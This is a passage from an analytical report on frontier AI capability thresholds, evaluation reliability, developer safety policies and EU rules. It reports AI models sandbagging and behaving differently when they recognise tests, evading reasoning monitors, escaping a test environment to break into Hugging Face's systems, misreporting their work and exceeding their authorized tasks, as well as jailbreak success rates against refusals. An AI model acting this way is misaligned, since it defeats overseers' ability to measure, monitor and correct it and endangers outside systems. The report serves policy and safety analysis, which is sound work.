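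According to Epoch AI, some people doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. A company could similarly underestimate a model if it tested one version and released a stronger one under the same name.

The amount of computing a tester allows for each attempt makes an even bigger difference. Testers measure it in tokens, which include everything the model reads and writes. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no successes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also covers a collection of narrower hacking tasks, where raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about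 2 hours to about 14. Whether those models crossed an 8-hour threshold would therefore depend on the token limit.

A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that a model usually uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. When a model runs out of tokens on a long task, the test records a failure even if the model was making progress. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

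*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects outside cybersecurity. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, usually with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the standard ones. Larger limits greatly improved scores on advanced mathematics and expert exam questions, and newer models usually scored higher at large limits. A test with a fixed limit can therefore understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last.

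More computing doesn't help with every task. AISI found that on a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, as in hacking, where an attack either works or fails. A person trying to grow a virus may wait days to learn whether a step worked, so biology scores may be less sensitive to the limit than cyber scores.

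### Faulty tests

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, because models had increasingly seen its contents in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It later audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

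An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken. Both groups reviewed only these tasks, so they would have missed any faults in tasks the filter had not flagged.

The faults push scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct programs because they check for details that the instructions never mention, while others are so weak that an incomplete program passes. The best model on the benchmark had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. If 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, so the benchmark result would not establish whether it had reached a threshold of 75% on those tasks.

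Models can also pass a task without solving it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

These faults also complicate the results of McFadyen and colleagues, who found that telling models whether each answer was correct helped most on SWE-bench Pro and one other benchmark. Part of the gain on SWE-bench Pro may have come from models guessing what an unfair test required.

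OpenAI uses coding benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so an error in a benchmark can affect a safety decision. Errors in tests for dangerous abilities may last longer, because developers and governments often keep those tests secret, so few outsiders can check them.

### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to put models in situations where hiding information or breaking rules would help them reach a goal. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), compares an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2.0% of cases for the early version and 20.6% for the late one.

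The researchers then edited the reasoning of another model, OpenAI's o3. The model behaved deceptively more often when they removed thoughts about being tested and less often when they added them, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). This is good evidence that awareness of the test changed the model's behavior, because the researchers changed that awareness directly.

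The study is weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because it was mainly about what models choose to do, not the most they can do. For a capability test, the main worry is deliberate sandbagging, which Apollo Research saw occasionally. As a worst case, suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks but fails every task that it recognizes as a test. It would score about 69% if it recognized 2% of the tasks, and about 56% if it recognized 20.6%. The second score would put it below a 60% threshold, even though it was no less capable.

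METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR might worry more if later models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Leaving a safety margin

One reply is that a measurement needn't be precise if the model is far from the threshold. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes (METR). Even the upper end of that interval is less than a quarter of the hypothetical 24-hour threshold. Anyone could conclude that the model was below the threshold without first settling who has the burden of proof.

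For models closer to the line, a company can add safeguards early. A company that fears its token limit understates time horizons sevenfold, as the lower limit did in AISI's hacking tasks, could act at a measured 3.4 hours instead of 24. But AISI estimates that METR's measured time horizons have been doubling about every four months, so a sevenfold margin means acting about a year earlier. If the original measurement was accurate, customers would face about a year of unnecessary restrictions.

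Margins also add up. If the company acted at 3.4 hours and used the upper end of the interval, even GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would need the safeguards.

A margin works well for random error and for tests that understate ability by a known amount, but not for a model that sandbags, because nobody knows how much ability it is hiding. A modest margin also wouldn't have covered the range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the highest was at least 24 times the lowest.

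### Writing the conditions into the threshold

A threshold can specify how to run the test. A fuller version of the invented rule might require safeguards if the upper end of the 95% interval exceeds 24 hours when testers give the release version of the model 100 million tokens per attempt and the developer's best harness. If the model cheated on a task, testers would fix the task and run it again. This would settle most disputes about harnesses, attempts, versions and scoring before anyone knew the result.

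But fixed conditions become outdated. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. A regulator could ask for two results, one under fixed conditions for comparison and one from the tester's best effort for the safety decision. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its harnesses, clearly labeled.

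AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by finding the point at which extra computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. This works only if the gains stop, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on AISI's simulated networks. In the narrower hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount (AISI). If that pattern held, repeating the gain from a twentyfold increase would mean going from 50 million tokens per attempt to a billion.

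In that case, the threshold could use as much computing as the relevant attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high compute limits show what well-funded groups might achieve, while results at low limits show what people with few resources could do. A threshold for attacks by novices could therefore use a lower limit than one for attacks by governments.

Stating the conditions of a test can't fix a flawed test or stop a model from recognizing that a realistic test is a test. It can also make it easier for a company to train its model to do badly under exactly those conditions, which is a reason to keep some of the tasks secret.

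### Outside testers

Outside testers help most by offsetting the company's incentives. They have no product to sell, and they can choose stronger harnesses or allow more attempts than the company would. They may also notice things that the company missed or might have preferred not to report.

They don't remove the other difficulties. METR, an outside tester, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and still couldn't produce a reliable number. METR also says that a traditional test before release can't establish whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

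An outside tester's independence can be limited too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that were based on private information. It therefore warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Several tests together

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, not on the time horizon.

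Using several tests protects against a fault in any one of them, but someone has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and suppose that the tests err independently:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Three tests, and any one is enough | 0.8% | 27% |
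| Three tests, and two must agree | 10% | 3% |
| Three tests, and all must agree | 49% | 0.1% |

The burden of proof again depends on the rule. If any one test is enough to trigger the safeguards, a developer has to pass all three to avoid them. If all three tests must agree, the developer can avoid the safeguards by passing just one, and almost half of the dangerous models get through. Requiring two to agree wrongly flags fewer safe models and misses fewer dangerous ones than a single test does.

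These gains shrink if the tests share a weakness. If all three use the same low token limit, or the model recognizes all of them as tests, they may all miss the same dangerous models. METR's evidence had some of this problem, because the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI. The trend is a more independent check, but it can fail when a threshold matters most. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better on hacking tasks than AISI's earlier trend predicted.

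## What developers did when a line was near or crossed

Developers have to decide what to do with a model even when its test results are as uncertain as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each treated models as having crossed a capability threshold because tests couldn't rule it out.

### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time required extra safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of the company's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic switched on the safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed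 the threshold, although it had ruled this out for earlier models. It didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, because making a good plan is much easier than making a working weapon.

Anthropic (2026) has since called this kind of result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

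OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. It released ChatGPT agent the next month and treated it as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

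In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out. Good scores on its hacking tests didn't settle the question, because the company regarded them as necessary for the High level but not sufficient.

In all three decisions, inconclusive evidence counted against the company, so the company bore the burden of proof. But it also judged whether it had met that burden. The company decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a crossing and, if it can't rule one out, whether its safeguards are good enough. Someone who thought that a company had cleared an earlier model too easily could complain but had no way to appeal the decision.

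Developers also gave up fairly little by being cautious in these cases. Anthropic says it could add its safeguards, which include filters on dangerous questions and answers, at a reasonable cost and without waiting for its rivals. The three cases are therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if uncertainty meant stopping a training run or giving up a product.

### How OpenAI paused work on Astra

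GPT-6 Astra was a harder test because OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had decided this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments.

OpenAI's rules call for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work that summer, but not all of it. The details come from its post of 1 September and from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August:

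| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Paused them right after the July break-in at Hugging Face, then reviewed them one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks |
| Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls | Paused it from 7 August, with a significant number of workloads still waiting on 18 August |
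| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held it back until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still held them back on 1 September |

The threshold wasn't the only cause of these pauses. OpenAI began the first pause in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, and it gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down in August. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have paused if Astra had come close to the Critical level without the break-in.

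It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own halting rule. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level, development should have stopped on 7 August until the company had specified safeguards. OpenAI could argue that its new security controls were those safeguards, so only work that didn't meet them had to stop. If reaching the level requires a definite finding, the rule didn't apply until 1 September, and by then the company had safeguards it considered good enough. For those 25 days, who had the burden of proof affected whether OpenAI had to stop work, and the framework's wording didn't clearly settle who had it.

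### The safeguards OpenAI accepted

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the flaws during training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. This was much more direct evidence than the companies had for the three earlier models.

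In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. To guard against criminal use, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to look for signs of misuse, and set stricter limits for accounts that seemed risky. To catch harmful actions by the model that nobody asked for, it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. It also restricted who could use the model's strongest cyber abilities.

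The clearest figure is Astra's refusal rate. When OpenAI tried a set of tricks for getting forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of tricks that worked fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But refusals aren't enough on their own. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. Classifiers and account checks have to catch the rest, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how much gets past all these safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had asked for a measurable target of this sort.

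To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks along with opportunities to attack the surrounding test system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the system in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but by the rule for clean records, even 100 such tests would show only that Astra's rate is below about 3%. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The results can differ because the two tests gave the models different opportunities for unauthorized action.

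OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on capability tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI responds that these tests were adversarial, and that without such instructions Astra breaks fewer restrictions than its predecessor. Astra's clean record and its greater ability to hide are consistent with METR's worry that models may learn to avoid detection, but they don't confirm it.

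Astra's release began on 3 September with a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An even smaller group of testers received its most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier. OpenAI planned to extend those features later to more people who defend computer systems.

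The restrictions on Critical models loosened quickly. By late October, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates Critical in cybersecurity, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, according to Help Net Security. Terra costs half as much per token as the model it replaced, and OpenAI gives copying invoices into accounting software as an example of a good use. It has the same protections as Astra, so a wide release may be reasonable if those protections work. But Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, so a later model could be far more dangerous than Terra without crossing another cyber threshold that requires the company to do more.

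### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic had already decided that the stricter levels of its Responsible Scaling Policy were unworkable. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0, the most significant revision since the policy began in 2023.

The zone of ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would let it show other companies and governments that they needed to act too, but it was often unsure whether its models had crossed. Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself, so it could respond to that uncertainty by adding safeguards. But "we can't rule it out" did little to persuade others, who were waiting for proof of danger.

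This explains why the thresholds didn't produce agreement, but it doesn't justify weakening them, since a company can keep adding safeguards whenever it is in doubt. The argument for weaker commitments depends on cost and on rivals. At higher levels, the policy would have required protection that Anthropic thought might be impossible for one company to build. Its example is RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model and which RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also expected governments to become more willing to help as the danger grew, but US politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth.

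Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, set out the argument that if Anthropic paused to add safeguards and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind and less careful companies might take the lead. Anthropic believes it would then lose its ability to do useful safety research and the world would be no safer. Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, a research institute, but their views aren't necessarily its own.

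The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a crossing, because declaring one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company with ambiguous results had every reason to conclude that it hadn't yet crossed the threshold, and vaguer evidence made that conclusion easier to defend. A threshold with drastic consequences can therefore leave the public less well informed than one with mild consequences. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its revised threshold for AI research, which doesn't require a pause, offers some support for this. Perhaps the company would have been as frank under the old rules, but it would have had more reason to hesitate.

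### What Anthropic dropped and what replaced it

Anthropic had described its old policy as a public promise that it wouldn't train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change.

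| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above an acceptable level | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| A model that can do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | An "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | No separate threshold for this ability |
| A model that greatly speeds up AI research | A higher threshold of its own | The only research threshold, where the whole industry "should" make a strong argument for safety |
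| Protection from theft by governments | A commitment for a later stage | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place for weapons risks | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |

The affirmative case was the part of the old policy that most clearly put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, much as in a safety case. The "strong argument" is similar, but Anthropic promises only to work toward it and doesn't make its own decisions depend on it. It also comes later, because Anthropic has removed the entry-level threshold.

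In place of these commitments, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all of the company's public models and any internal models it thinks add significant risk. Each report explains how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and its safeguards relate to one another, and why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it grades itself.

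By replacing an implied promise to pause with reporting, the rewrite moved Anthropic's policy away from restriction and closer to the disclosure that California's law requires. Disclosure can still have some effect, because the August report gave METR figures it could use to check how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. An implied promise to pause would not have provided those figures.

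However, the policy requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted its report. The first condition is demanding, as the model must be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. When either condition isn't met, Anthropic may invite reviewers but doesn't have to.

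### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use an exception in the policy to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow.

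They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy let the company weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, so all its commitments were conditional in principle. Some people complained that Anthropic had let them believe otherwise, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct that impression.

They worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. Because pausing would have required a sacrifice, it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, which might have moved others to act. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic says in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptable but defends the release anyway.

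Other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might copy the weaker promises without the reports. Williams and Freund also think the argument about rivals implies that, if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

Anthropic also had options beyond these three that would have kept more of the old policy. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have required board approval for any model above a certain level of capability, or promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Neither would have forced it to stop while rivals carried on. The argument about rivals is a much better reason to drop an unconditional pause than to leave so much of the rest of the policy voluntary.

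### Marginal risk

Much of this disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and with either one on the market, criminals would carry out five extra successful attacks a century (an invented figure). Criminals need only one of the models, so having both on the market would still lead to five extra attacks.

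If only one company withdraws its model, criminals use the other company's model, and there are still five attacks. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its model has a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both models would prevent all five attacks.

Marginal risk therefore measures what happens if this company alone acts differently. That is a sensible measure for a company that can't influence its rivals. A regulator that can restrict both companies should look at the total risk, because it would approve both models if it judged each by its marginal risk.

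Anthropic has to estimate both overall and marginal risk in its Risk Reports, so it could report that the industry as a whole is creating an unacceptable risk even though Anthropic's own model adds little to it. If marginal risk is part of the reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. This makes it harder for managers to rely on the marginal-risk argument casually, though both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

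Companies can also underestimate marginal risk, which makes a release easier to justify. A rival's model may look equally useful to criminals on a benchmark but be slower, more expensive or harder to find. If criminals preferred the new model for any of these reasons, releasing it would lead to more attacks. Williams and Freund say that keeping both the pause promise and the exception for rivals would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it wasn't.

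### Adjusting to rivals

OpenAI's framework also has an exception related to rivals. The company can use it only if it says so publicly, the total risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.

In the example, suppose OpenAI's safeguards would limit its model to one extra attack a century if no other model were available. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and the total rises to five whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI could then loosen its safeguards until its model would allow four on its own. OpenAI would still meet every condition, because the total would still be five and its model would still be safer than the rival's.

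If the rival later adds good safeguards, though, OpenAI's looser ones become the main problem and the total is four when it could have been one. The exception is safe only if the company reverses the adjustment promptly. OpenAI does promise to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges, but by then customers may have grown used to the looser version. (If the rival has published its model's weights, it can't fix the problem afterwards, so there may be nothing to reverse.)

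In 2023, Anthropic's policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That condition is easier to meet than OpenAI's, which requires the rival to have released a system. Anthropic said that if it used this exception, it would also put significant effort into urging the US government to regulate.

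Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy began with strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if rivals fell short. Version 3.0 begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies should lead to similar safeguards when all companies are careful or all are careless, but they differ when nobody is sure what rivals are doing. The burden of proof has moved from those who want weaker safeguards to those who want stronger ones.

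Conversely, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, the new policy commits it to making a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy this clause. If they did, one company's discovery of a better filter could raise the standard for all of them.

When OpenAI released Astra, it said that its own safeguards reduced the risk enough, rather than relying on its exception. Outsiders can partly test that claim by trying to get past the safeguards.

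### What applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios described their model as another unreleased one, separate from Astra. OpenAI hadn't yet placed any model at the Critical level, so its rule requiring safeguards during development didn't apply. The agents were at the High level at most, where the framework requires safeguards before external release and, for cyber models, before large-scale internal use, but arguably not for a test.

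OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in its monitoring in its August post. It had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers at the time, which were stronger than those for models in the laboratory, would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

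Capability thresholds have a design weakness. Testers need to see a model's full capabilities to find out whether it has crossed one, so they remove filters and encourage it to carry out attacks. The rule requires safeguards once the test is over, but the test itself may be the riskiest thing anyone has done with the model so far. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because developers would still have to run the test to find out whether the model had crossed it. They need security during the test that fits what the model *might* be able to do.

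Since then, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule applies before anyone has decided which threshold a new model has reached. OpenAI now also trains frontier models without live internet access. When OpenAI replayed records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a fair test of whether the system could recognize a known incident, but it is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new one, because OpenAI built it knowing what had happened.

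A smaller incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, and the monitors alerted staff within 15 minutes. Mint reports that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company had said in August that, for its highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, staff responded more slowly than the rule required. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

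Anthropic also found that its models had breached outside systems during tests. It could not have anticipated this from its thresholds, because none of the main ones specifically concerns cyberattacks. The old policy had listed cyber operations as something to assess, though not as a formal category, and version 3.0 removed that listing without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

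### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

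The capability thresholds can't explain this decision. GPT-6.1 Astra probably reached the Critical cyber level, since its predecessor and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra both did, and OpenAI released both of those models. GPT-6.1 Astra differed in its behavior, and OpenAI's framework measures capabilities. The framework does require safeguards against misaligned actions in models with strong cyber abilities, so OpenAI could have treated the bad results as a failure of those safeguards. But OpenAI has not published a limit on how often a model may mislead its users before the company must hold it back.

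Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind the problem. The new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, which customers want, but a model that works harder to get past obstacles may also try to get past a user's restrictions. A single round of training could therefore make an agent more useful and less safe without much change in the abilities that hacking or biology tests measure.

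OpenAI's unpublished bar did something here that its published thresholds couldn't, which is a reason to let people judge the whole model. But OpenAI could have decided differently without anyone outside the company noticing. xAI's dishonesty cutoff was easy to check but had little connection with catastrophic risk.

### Delays that no threshold required

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

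Anthropic paused in the same year that it stopped implying it would. Its policy didn't require the pause, even though the company had just announced that it had met the AI research threshold. Evidently, a company can pause without having promised to. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants, and Amodei still described stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

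The delay had no obvious financial penalty at first. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, and the financial cost will depend on what rivals release before Anthropic's next model is ready.

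Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. If a new generation takes 120 days, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%. If AI eventually cut that to 30 days, the wait would lengthen it by up to 47%. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. A fixed wait therefore has little effect now and a larger one if progress speeds up, and nobody has to measure whether the company has crossed a line.

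OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to A News, the first shared threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. This would measure the developer's control as well as the model's strength. OpenAI's existing capability levels don't capture how hard a model is to monitor, which increased as Astra became more capable. A strict version of the threshold would have required OpenAI to show that its monitors still worked well enough before building anything stronger than Astra. That would have been difficult, because Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in OpenAI's own tests.

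## Who must prove what under the laws and bills of 2026

OpenAI judged for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws required developers to convince an official that a model was safe before releasing it. Their laws put narrower burdens on developers. The main American proposals for stopping a dangerous model put most of the burden of proof on the government.

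### Above and below 10^25 in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rule that ties a burden of proof to a threshold. Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 52 lets the developer rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission, by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that doesn't present systemic risks. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the classification stands.

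Suppose two models have equally ambiguous benchmark scores, but one took 0.9 × 10^25 operations to train and the other took 1.1 × 10^25. Systemic-risk duties apply to the larger model unless its developer finds grounds to remove them, but they apply to the smaller one only if the Commission finds grounds to designate it. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the developer loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

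"Sufficiently substantiated" is a vague standard of proof, with no probability attached. A developer's best argument is probably that its model is far behind the frontier, because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Benchmark scores could help show this for an old or inefficient model, but the argument would be much harder to make for a model close to the frontier.

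A successful rebuttal frees the developer from the extra duties for systemic-risk models: testing the model (including by attacking it), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The developer must still meet the ordinary duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. A failed rebuttal doesn't keep the model off the market, so a developer whose model is wrongly treated as a systemic risk just has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork.

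### Risk acceptance criteria

The EU's code of practice describes one way to carry out the systemic-risk duties. A developer that signs it must set in advance the risk acceptance criteria it will use to judge each systemic risk. These are normally measurable tiers of capability, and the developer can add estimates of risk or measures of how the model tends to behave. It must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin, and continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

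Suppose a company decides that a model scoring 60 on a virology test would pose an unacceptable risk, but the test might understate a model's ability by 10 points. With a 10-point margin, the company has to treat a model that scores 52 as if it had reached 60. Uncertainty then counts against the model, as it would if the developer had to prove the model safe.

But the developer writes the criteria and is the first to apply them. It reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. Signing the code is also voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, so it has to defend its method as well as its results.

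The Commission bears more of the burden if it wants to intervene later. It can demand safeguards when its own evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Where necessary, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

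### Publishing a plan in California, New York and Illinois

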